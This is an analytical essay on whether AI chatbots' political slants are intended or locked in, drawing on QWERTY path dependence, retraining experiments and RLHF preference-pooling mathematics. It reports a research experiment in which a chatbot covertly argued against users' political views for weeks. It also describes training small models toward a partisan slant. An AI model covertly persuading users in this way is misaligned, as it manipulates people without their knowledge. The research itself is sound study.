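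Guidelines can be strong evidence of intent when they name a political target, as in xAI's instruction to raters to look out for "woke ideology". Occasionally a law states the purpose, as with China's rules on what AI models may generate.

A company's published aims are much stronger evidence of intent when they are embarrassing. OpenAI's statement that political biases were "bugs, not features" is little evidence of what it intended, because an honest company and a dishonest one would both publish it. An admission that OpenAI wanted a political slant would be strong evidence, because a company without that aim would have little reason to make it.

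The most useful testimony comes from someone who was present when the decision was made and can say who gave the order and when. Shapiro partly meets that standard. A former employee who describes an AI company's general atmosphere is a weaker witness than Shapiro.

Staff politics is even weaker evidence of intent. A staff that votes almost entirely the same way is about as likely at a company that tilted its model deliberately as at one that never thought about it. It may even support an accidental explanation, because people who agree can easily fail to notice a shared assumption in the answers they approve.

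An output can look intended even when it wasn't. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions looked as if management had ordered them, but xAI's explanation involved no such order.

The ranking is only a default, because a named engineer's dated notes may be more informative than a vague rater guideline. Collier likewise warns against applying his four categories rigidly.

### The US order against "woke AI"

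President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, makes intent part of a rule for buying AI by banning judgements that developers "intentionally encode". Agencies began implementing it over the following year. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told them to include the order's requirements in all new contracts for language models and to update their procurement policies by March 2026. His guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

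Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, resources for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about system prompts, content filters, training activities and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. Vought's list doesn't mention rater guidelines or records of why a developer made a change. An agency that used the whole list could therefore learn a good deal about whether a model has a slant, but much less about whether anyone intended it.

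The enforcement rules partly avoid this problem. Vought told agencies to make the requirements material to the contract, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that refuses after an agency has pointed out a slant can no longer say it didn't know about it. Under the *Feeney* standard, though, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The vendor might refuse because the correction would be expensive or make the model less accurate.

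By October 2026 there were signs that the government was moving towards judging models by their outputs. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, issued a contract clause that could be used immediately and was due to become mandatory on 19 October, while formal rulemaking continued. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that the agency had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and now required "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and this test requires no proof of intent. But Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. Without a stated baseline, an official could apply it to almost any answer the administration disliked.

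The Pentagon kept the order's original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon calls compliance mandatory and gives buyers template contract language. Harper also quotes the order's example of an "ideological dogma", DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), which Vought left out when he restated the rule. By the standards of *Arlington Heights*, the original wording is good evidence of which slant most concerned the administration.

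The order could also lead a developer to slant a model on purpose. If a company moved a balanced model to the right to win a federal contract, it would have intended the shift even if it cared only about the money, because the shift was its means of getting the contract.

### What Anthropic's staff believe

In November 2026, an Axios report about beliefs inside Anthropic started a public argument. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". An old product-vision slide, revealed in litigation,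 described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026). He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic, although Castro says he pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had supported democratic oversight. Axios stood by its report.

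Even if everything in the Axios report is correct, it doesn't follow that Anthropic trains Claude to promote a handover of power. Neither Mills nor Castro says that it does, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion. The reported belief is about what people should do with future systems much more capable than humans. Supporting a claim about Claude would require evidence that the people who decide how to train Claude share the belief and made a particular training choice because of it.

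In *Arlington Heights*, some residents who spoke against the proposed housing might have been hostile to minorities, but the trial court found that the evidence didn't show this had motivated the village's decision, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand. Similarly, an opinion that some Anthropic employees hold is not necessarily the reason for a decision by those who write Claude's constitution.

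The belief also seems to be widespread elsewhere. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, and added that people who hold it don't always think a handover would be good. If the belief is that common, we would expect to find it among Anthropic's staff whether or not the company had designed Claude to encourage a handover, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. Collier points out that several straws in the wind can add up to important evidence, but ten more employees with the same belief would mainly strengthen the evidence that it is common at Anthropic.

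Amodei's remarks deserve more weight than his employees' opinions because he helps decide what the company does. But Mills notes that Amodei also wants people to keep control of many decisions, even some that AI would make better. His remarks also concern which decisions people should give to AI, not how Claude should discuss the subject. The only training choice in Mills's report suggests the opposite intention, since a spokesperson said Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. A company's description of itself is weak evidence, but outsiders can test Claude's behaviour.

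A researcher could start by asking Claude for the best cases for and against giving AI more authority, then comparing the answers. If Claude consistently argued better for more authority, that would be evidence of a slant. A rater guideline that rewarded slanted answers would be evidence that Anthropic intended the slant.

### Does intent matter?

Winner would object that this search for motives misses the most important cases. The researchers who developed the tomato harvester weren't trying to ruin small farmers, so they would easily pass the *Feeney* test. AI has similar cases, such as the WildChat conversations that made a small Llama model more neutral about immigration. An investigator who looked only for deliberate political choices would have no reason to examine that dataset.

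A rule based on intent can also reward ignorance. A company that never tests its models for political slant can truthfully say it didn't know about any, while one that tests, finds a slant and releases the model anyway leaves a record that an accuser can use. Vought's guidance reduces this problem by letting agencies ask for the results of bias tests, but it doesn't require them to ask.

These are good reasons to take a slant seriously whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers can establish that a model has a slant, and what caused it, without knowing anyone's motive. *Griggs* shows that a legal remedy doesn't have to depend on motive either, since Duke Power had to give up its requirements regardless of why it had adopted them.

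Motive can still affect which remedy will work. If a slant came from a badly chosen group of raters and the developer does not want it, a reliable test result may be enough to get the developer to recruit different raters or weigh their judgements differently. If the developer wanted the slant, the same result would only confirm that the plan had worked. The developer could also reverse any correction in the next version, so a lasting remedy would need outside pressure, such as a contract condition or a disclosure rule. A slant that persists only because the developer keeps restoring it is not locked in, however long it persists, because the developer could stop at any time.

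## Testing whether the values are locked in

A slant can also last without anyone restoring it, because changing it would take more money or effort than anyone is willing to spend. Showing that a slant is locked in requires finding out whether the developers would choose differently if changing it took no money or effort, and what stops them.

### Typewriters and path dependence

Winner thought that people have the most freedom over a technology when they first introduce it. Later, their choices become "strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". For a chatbot, the equipment is the trained model, the investment is the market around it, and the habits are those of its users. A slant could be hard to change in one of these and easy to change in the others, so each needs its own test.

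Economists have a more exact account of how early choices become fixed, and their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his early typewriter by trial and error so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers were soon selling typewriters without these arms, some with a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines also began offering QWERTY.

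David argued that a typewriter was only useful with a typist who knew its layout. The more typists learned QWERTY, the more reason employers had to buy QWERTY machines, which gave the next typist a reason to learn it too. Because it was cheaper to rearrange a machine's keys than to retrain a typist, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David called the result "the wrong system". Economists call a process like this path-dependent, meaning that early and perhaps accidental events strongly affect its outcome.

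Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how chance can decide such a contest. In a version with invented numbers, half of all buyers prefer keyboard A by ten points and half prefer keyboard B by ten points. They arrive in random order, and each sale of a keyboard makes that keyboard worth one point more to later buyers. At first everyone buys their favourite. But if chance puts A more than ten sales ahead, every later buyer will choose A, including those who prefer B. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily reverse the outcome.

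A self-reinforcing lead doesn't always produce a single winner, though. David compares the process to drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue, the share of red eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. One colour takes over only if the reinforcement is stronger than in this example. An early lead for one kind of chatbot could therefore leave a lasting mixture instead of a monopoly.

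### The evidence against QWERTY

David's example has not held up well. The strongest evidence that the keyboard August Dvorak patented in the 1930s was better came from a US Navy experiment during the Second World War. David reported that faster typing had repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, and the Library of Congress (2023) puts the gain in output at about 74%. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis searched several libraries for the study before they found a copy, which belonged to an organization called Dvorak International.

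*Typing Errors* (Liebowitz and Margolis, Reason, 1996) describes a Navy study in which 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard for 83 hours and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Another 18 retrained on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which understated their progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half, so the real gain was probably 50% or more. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

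*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) concludes that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. It cites three ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's keyboard ahead, but only by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. With a 5% gain, a typist who had spent 83 hours retraining would need another 1,660 hours of typing to make up the time, or about ten months of full-time work. Staying with QWERTY may simply have been sensible. The US government announced a trial of Dvorak's keyboard in 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY, even though it bought the machines and employed the typists, and so could have changed both at once more easily than most.

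Other evidence also suggests this kind of lock-in is rare. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for it in laboratory markets and found no case of an inferior product persisting. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their view that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. But people in a laboratory market haven't spent ten years practising on one product, so the experiments may leave out what makes switching hard.

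Liebowitz and Margolis also argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that economists were using one term for very different claims. Sometimes an early choice lasts and does no harm, like the side where someone first parted their hair. Sometimes people choose well given what they know and later learn that another option would have been better. They make an avoidable mistake only if a better option is feasible, they could know about it, and they still don't end up with it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two situations are common but doubt that the third is.

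Liebowitz and Margolis don't count an option as feasible if reaching it would cost more than it is worth. This makes avoidable mistakes very hard to find, because they treat the cost of switching, which David sees as a cause of lock-in, as a reason to say that nothing has gone wrong. David was explaining why an outcome had lasted, while Liebowitz and Margolis were asking whether it was inefficient. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied that his critics had misjudged what path dependence implies for policy, and suggested that economists' resistance to the idea was itself an example of it.

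Someone who says that a chatbot's politics are locked in needs evidence that an early choice made change expensive or difficult, which is David's part of the argument. They also need a feasible alternative, as Liebowitz and Margolis insist. Researchers can compare keyboards by timing typists, but people disagree about which politics is better, so the alternative can't be "better" in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. A workable substitute is to ask whether the developer or the users would pick a different slant, or less of one, if switching took no money or effort.

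### Value lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for something much larger, an event after which a single value system, or set of value systems, persists for an extremely long time. He worries that whoever controls advanced AI could use it to keep their own values in force indefinitely.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) describe how this might happen. Computers could store a detailed record of a group's values and correct any copying errors, which would prevent the drift seen when people pass values on to their children. AI systems with human-level abilities could then interpret those values and staff an institution strong enough to suppress every rival. They argue that such an institution could pursue its values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

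This argument is about what would be technically possible. It depends on AI that can do everything people do and on an institution that nobody can challenge, and a chatbot's answers about immigration are not evidence of either. ChatGPT is four years old. If a slant survived all its versions because removing it cost too much, economists would call that lock-in, but a claim that the values were locked in permanently would need further evidence.

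MacAskill's scenario also shows that lock-in depends on whose options we consider. Everyone would be locked in except the institution at the top, which would go on choosing its values.

### Retraining the model

Whether a chatbot's political values are locked in depends partly on who is trying to change them. Anyone with modest equipment can retrain an open model, and people already do this to remove refusals. But only OpenAI can retrain the model behind ChatGPT, so a slant in that model may be easy for the company to change but impossible for its users.

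It can take little retraining to give an open model a political slant. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda pushed two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, towards the political right or left. They started with posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, for the right, and from Democratic forums on Reddit for the left. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, removed posts that were of poor quality or off message. For each remaining post, it wrote an instruction, an answer that fitted the target ideology and an answer that contradicted it. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train the small models to prefer the fitting answers. In one example, the writer of the preferred answer checks facts with Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer relies on the New York Times and the BBC.

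The method takes little compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers to adjust. An adapter can instead use two thin grids, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product has the same shape as the large one. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

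Agiza and colleagues report that the method worked on both models. But they designed and added the slant themselves, and it was easy to remove because deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. A slant that came from billions of web pages may be harder to remove.

An experiment from August 2026 comes closer to testing whether a slant can be removed. Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on one-sided articles, which cut its even-handedness from 82% to about 50%. They then trained another copy on the same articles, but labelled each one with its slant, such as "strong progressive". When asked for unbiased answers, this copy scored 64.8%, recovering a little under half of the loss. A copy trained with the labels in random order scored 49.4%, so the improvement came from the labels being accurate rather than from the extra text.

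Harris and colleagues show that slanted training can leave a model slanted even when it is asked to be neutral. That would be some evidence of stickiness if a label or an instruction were the only possible remedy, but developers have others, including retraining on balanced articles. Harris and colleagues did not try this, so their result doesn't show how hard it would be to remove the slant.

Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better than their predecessors on their makers' bias tests, which is evidence that some political behaviour changes quickly when a developer wants it to. Each company designed the test its models improved on, so the gains may not extend to other measures of slant. Even so, the gains make it hard to argue that even-handedness is fixed when a company first trains a model.

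xAI is a more interesting case because it set out to move its model's politics. But the tests of Grok described earlier used different methods on different versions, so they can't show how far it moved. To find out, someone would have to give the same test to every version of Grok.

A fairly simple experiment would settle whether a particular model's political slant is locked in. Researchers would take a slant that came from ordinary training and try to remove it with a system prompt, then with an adapter, then by repeating all of post-training. At each step they would record the cost, how much slant remained and whether the model had become worse at other tasks. They should also train the repaired model on something unrelated, such as coding, and test it again. Tam found that partisan structure can survive inside a model whose answers look neutral, so an apparent repair might not last.

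### Alternatives in the market

Even if a developer can't or won't change its model, users may be able to leave. David's conditions for lock-in apply only weakly to someone who uses a chatbot at home, because they can switch without needing other people to switch too. Railways, by contrast, rarely change gauge unless their neighbours do. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, attributes this to the fact that a railway that converts alone can no longer run its trains on its neighbours' track.

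A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations gives users a reason to stay with it, but they can take some of that memory to another chatbot. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited people to use a new chatbot and asked those who already used AI to have their usual chatbot write a handoff document about them. After four weeks, users rated their trust in the new chatbot at 3.42 out of 5 on average, up from 3.27. The researchers were paying them to use it, so this doesn't show that people would switch without being paid. Businesses probably find switching harder, because they have built and tested software around a particular model.

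Switching models only helps if the alternatives differ, and most models leaned left both in people's ratings and in role-play. Someone who wanted a right-leaning chatbot in 2026 could use Grok, but had few other well-known options. But a slant that most models share isn't necessarily locked in. The models may have learned it from the same web text, or their developers may each have made the same choice and been content with it.

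Training new models on text written by older ones could turn a shared slant into lock-in, because new developers would build on the older models' politics, much as manufacturers built keyboards for typists who already knew QWERTY. This happens to some extent. Bhatia and colleagues found that small models picked up a neutral or supportive stance on immigration, depending on which set of machine-written answers they were trained on.

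How long such a slant lasts depends on how much of the data is inherited. Suppose, for illustration, that half of each new model's politics comes from its predecessor's text and the rest from neutral sources. Half the slant then remains after one generation and an eighth after three. If nine tenths is inherited, 73% remains after three generations. So the slant fades unless nearly all the data is inherited or the supposedly neutral sources are also full of older models' writing.

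A model that writes training data does not have to pass on its own politics. In *PoliTune*, the same Llama model wrote both sides' answers to the same instructions. When asked about President Biden's policies, it wrote one answer about their "devastating consequences" and another about the lives they had improved. A developer who knows that a dataset leans to one side can have the model write a different one, so the greater risk is that a developer never checks.

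### Effects on users

A model's slant could also become fixed in its users, but only if their views change and stay changed. The study by Velez and colleagues is the best test so far of whether views change in ordinary use. After four weeks with the chatbot, 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota were split at random into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

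Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the shift was about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the effect on that question may have been zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up with 40% of its users, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who got at least one persuasive conversation because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The third of users whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom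 third, yet their views shifted no more. The covert chatbot's arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

An ordinary political slant could have a larger effect than this treatment, because it can affect answers on hundreds of topics for years, whereas the experiment covered one policy for eight weeks. It could also have a smaller effect, because the researchers chose a policy on which few Americans have firm views and told the chatbot to argue, while a model with an accidental lean has no such instruction.

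Lock-in also requires the change to last. The researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, so it may have faded within days. A side experiment suggests that such shifts may fade partly but not completely. Users whose chatbot gave them a favourable picture of social media became 0.168 standard deviations more positive about it than users who got a balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% as large.

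Users exposed to the covert persuasion also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it. Both differences were only about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and the paid participants didn't measurably reduce their use. This reaction puts only weak market pressure on a company, although one that persuaded more aggressively would presumably face more.

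### When models learn from the people they influence

Developers train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If chatbots have already changed those people's views, the next models will learn the changed views and repeat them. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could leave a whole population confident in a false belief.

In their mathematical model, each user gathers some evidence of their own and also consults an AI. The AI has built its belief out of all the users' beliefs, but each user treats it as an independent source and so counts their own opinion twice. The AI then learns the users' new, more confident beliefs, and the double counting starts again. The group can lock in to a false belief if

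(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1,

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other party's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, the loop takes over once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1.

Taken literally, the condition is far too easy to meet. With a billion users, a trust of 0.00004 in each direction would meet it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the AI divides a fixed amount of trust among its users, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some people may, but this is a much stronger assumption than a trust of 0.1. The model also concerns questions that have a true answer, and many political disputes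 don't have one.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and consulted an "authority" that had read all the others' opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple averaging would have kept a balanced group near the middle, so something in the language model probably pushed the opinions outwards. The copies were also told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence from outside, so the simulation is better evidence about GPT-4.1 Nano than about people.

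Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's models. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

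Even a solid result of this kind would not be enough to show lock-in. People may raise fewer ideas with a chatbot without changing their minds about any of them, and a year is too short to show that a change is irreversible.

A simpler model, with illustrative numbers, helps to show what determines how much of a slant ends up in people's views. Call the average user's position *p* and the chatbot's position *m*. In each round, users move a fraction *a* of the gap towards the chatbot, and retraining moves the chatbot a fraction *b* of the gap towards its users:

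new *p* = *p* + *a*(*m* − *p*)

new *m* = *m* + *b*(*p* − *m*)

Each round multiplies the gap by 1 − *a* − *b*, so when *a* and *b* are small, the gap shrinks steadily towards zero. Users and the chatbot close it in the ratio *a* to *b*, so users end up moving *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the original gap.

| *a* | *b* | Share of the gap that users move | Rounds for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% | 1 |
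| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9% | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 34 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 69 |

If the chatbot starts ten points to the left of its users, they finish 0.2 points further left in the top row and five points further left when *b* is 0.01. Users are equally easy to influence in every row. The results differ because a chatbot that learns slowly from its users stays to their left for longer, which gives it more time to shift their views.

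The covert persuasion experiment gives a very rough estimate of *a*. If a round lasts eight weeks and the chatbot's position was two standard deviations from the user's, a shift of 0.034 means *a* is about 0.017. Outsiders can't estimate *b*, because they don't know how strongly users' opinions affect the next model's training.

In this model, a chatbot that learns more from its users does less lasting damage, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that more learning makes lock-in more likely. The results differ because Qiu and colleagues' model includes confidence. Each pass through the loop in their model makes everyone more certain, until new evidence barely changes their views. The simpler model tracks only positions, so it can't represent people becoming harder to persuade. Which model fits better depends partly on whether talking to chatbots makes people more certain of their views, which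 a survey could measure.

The simple model also leaves out a developer who renews the slant, perhaps by applying the same rater guidelines to every version. The chatbot's slant then stays fixed, as in the bottom row, and users' views eventually move all the way to it. After 50 rounds with *a* at 0.01, they would have moved about 39% of the way. The chatbot's slant would not be locked in, since the developer could stop renewing it, but users' views would stay where they were by then.

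They would stay there only because nothing else in the model affects people. Suppose friends, news and experience pull users a fraction *c* of the way back towards their original position in each round. If the chatbot also learns from its users, both eventually drift all the way back. If the developer keeps renewing the slant, users settle *a*/(*a* + *c*) of the way across the gap, which is a fifth if *c* is four times *a*. The fading effect in the social media experiment suggests that *c* is above zero.

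### Evidence for and against

At every level, the most useful evidence comes from someone who wanted a change and tried to make it.

| Level | Evidence for lock-in | Evidence against lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer tries to remove the slant and fails, or succeeds only at great expense or by making the model worse at other things. The slant returns after unrelated training. | A short retraining removes the slant, other abilities survive, and the slant stays away in later versions. |
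| Market | Users or businesses want a different slant but stay because moving costs too much. New developers inherit the slant and can't afford other data. | Dissatisfied users move easily to models with a different slant. Developers who start from the same data produce models with different politics. |
| People | Views move, stay moved after people stop using the chatbot, and then pull later models the same way. | Views drift back, or later models don't follow them. |

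There is no fixed cost of removal above which a slant counts as locked in, so a claim of lock-in should state the cost and who would have to pay it. It helps to compare that cost with what the developer already spends on a new version. If removing the slant would add a few days to post-training that the company was going to repeat anyway, the slant isn't locked in, even if it has lasted for years. If removing it would require building a new base model from different text, it is reasonable to call the slant locked in until the company next builds one.

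## Case one: preference training that pools everyone's judgements

A chatbot may lean left because it picked up its raters' opinions, as people who blame the raters assume, but preference training can also leave a model much more one-sided than the people who trained it. If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the finished model may give that answer 98% of the time, even though nobody wanted that.

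### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose raters choose between two answers to a question about immigration. Answer A favours more immigration and answer B favours less. The reward model gives each answer a score, its reward, and developers usually connect rewards to choices with the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards, the probability that a rater prefers A is

*P* = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))),

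where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. Rearranging gives the difference between the rewards:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Each answer has one reward for everybody. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the difference between the two rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that using a single reward treats raters as interchangeable, so a conflict of values looks like random error about a shared standard. A difference of 0.41 could come from raters who all lean slightly towards A, or from two camps, one certain that A is better and the other certain that B is.

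The next stage trains the language model to earn high rewards. To stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward model, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The strength of the penalty is β. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.) If the starting model gives answer A with probability *q*, the best new probability *p* is the one that maximizes

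*p* *r*(A) + (1 − *p*) *r*(B) − β [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

The part in square brackets, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they move apart. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *q*/(1 − *q*) × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B))/β).

Putting in the difference in rewards from the Bradley-Terry model turns this into a simple rule:

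new odds on A = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β).

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, its odds are 1. With β = 1, the new odds are 0.6/0.4, so the model gives answer A 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds are (0.6/0.4)^10, about 58 to 1, so it gives answer A 98% of the time. The table shows the results for other majorities.

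| Raters who prefer A | Model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Without any penalty, even a 51% majority would make the model give answer A every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the minority's preference can disappear even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. The paper calls this extreme case "preference collapse".

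The starting model matters too. If it gives answer A 10% of the time and 60% of raters prefer A, training with β = 1 raises the figure to only 14%, while β = 0.1 raises it to 87%. The model therefore keeps much of its original lean when the penalty is strong (high β), but a modest majority of raters can overrule that lean when the penalty is weak.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects reduce the raters' judgements on each pair to a majority vote. The vote amplifies the majority's preference before this stage begins. If five raters compare each pair and 60% of all raters prefer A, most of the five will choose A about 68% of the time, and the reward model will learn from the 68% rather than the 60%.

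The rule describes where training would end if it reached the best possible result, but real training usually stops sooner. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a small Llama model on one-sided preferences with PPO, its stance on immigration barely changed. The 98% figure is therefore not a forecast for ChatGPT or Claude.

### When raters have more than two answers to choose from

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to another answer picked at random. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give every answer its own reward.

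This rule can rank a compromise above the majority's favourite. Suppose the immigration example also has a balanced answer, C, and 55% of raters rank the answers A, C, B, while the other 45% rank them C, B, A. A's Borda count is 55%, because 55% of raters prefer it to each alternative. C's is 72.5%, because everyone prefers it to B and 45% prefer it to A, so C comes first. If raters compare each pair equally often and the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, training with β = 0.1 would make it give the balanced answer more than 99% of the time.

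Pooling doesn't always make a model more partisan. If both sides can tolerate a balanced answer, pooling may produce a model that almost never takes sides. This may partly explain why Tam's finished Llama laid out several perspectives where its base model had picked one. Halpern and colleagues note the classic complaint that the Borda count rewards bland options over divisive ones.

The result also depends on which answers the raters see, and Halpern and colleagues describe how near-copies of an answer can change it. If raters in the example compared nine differently worded versions of A with one B and one C, the versions of A would overtake C, although no rater had changed their mind. Developers usually have a model write the answers, so a model that already tends to write answers like A could tip the result towards A.

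Raters could tip the result on purpose. If the 55% who favour A pretended to like the balanced answer, C, least, its Borda count would fall to 45% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from voting theory to show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. The slant would then be deliberate, but the raters would be responsible for it and the company might not know.

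Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company asks high school students to rate a chatbot that gives college admissions advice. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few who need it. If the reward model isn't given the raters' incomes, it can't account for one group caring far more than the other.

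With a single rater, repeated comparisons would reveal how strongly that person felt, because people waver more over close calls. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains why this inference fails when each comparison may come from a different user. A 60% majority for option A then shows how many people prefer it, but reveals little about how much it matters to them.

### Ways to preserve disagreement

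Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety in the model's answers. In theory, a 60% preference among raters then stays at 60% in the model. When tested, the method reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's by about 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for a smaller model. Matching the rater pool more closely is an improvement for the public only if the pool resembles the public.

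Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range may mean that raters are split. They tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without anyone labelling it. A developer still has to decide what the model should say when raters disagree.

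Other methods keep track of individual raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites "jury learning", which retains dissenting views instead of collapsing them into a majority label. It also cites work in which models that preserved each rater's perspective beat majority voting on subjective tasks. But the same paper argues that one person may judge differently under different working conditions, so not every disagreement reflects a lasting difference in values.

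Tracking raters separately can increase the majority's influence. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is. On a public dataset with 227 raters, this raised Llama 3 8B's score on a general test of chat quality from 36.7 to 41.1. The gain is useful if the unreliable raters are careless. But on a political question, a rater who often disagrees with the others might also look careless, and the method would then give that rater less weight.

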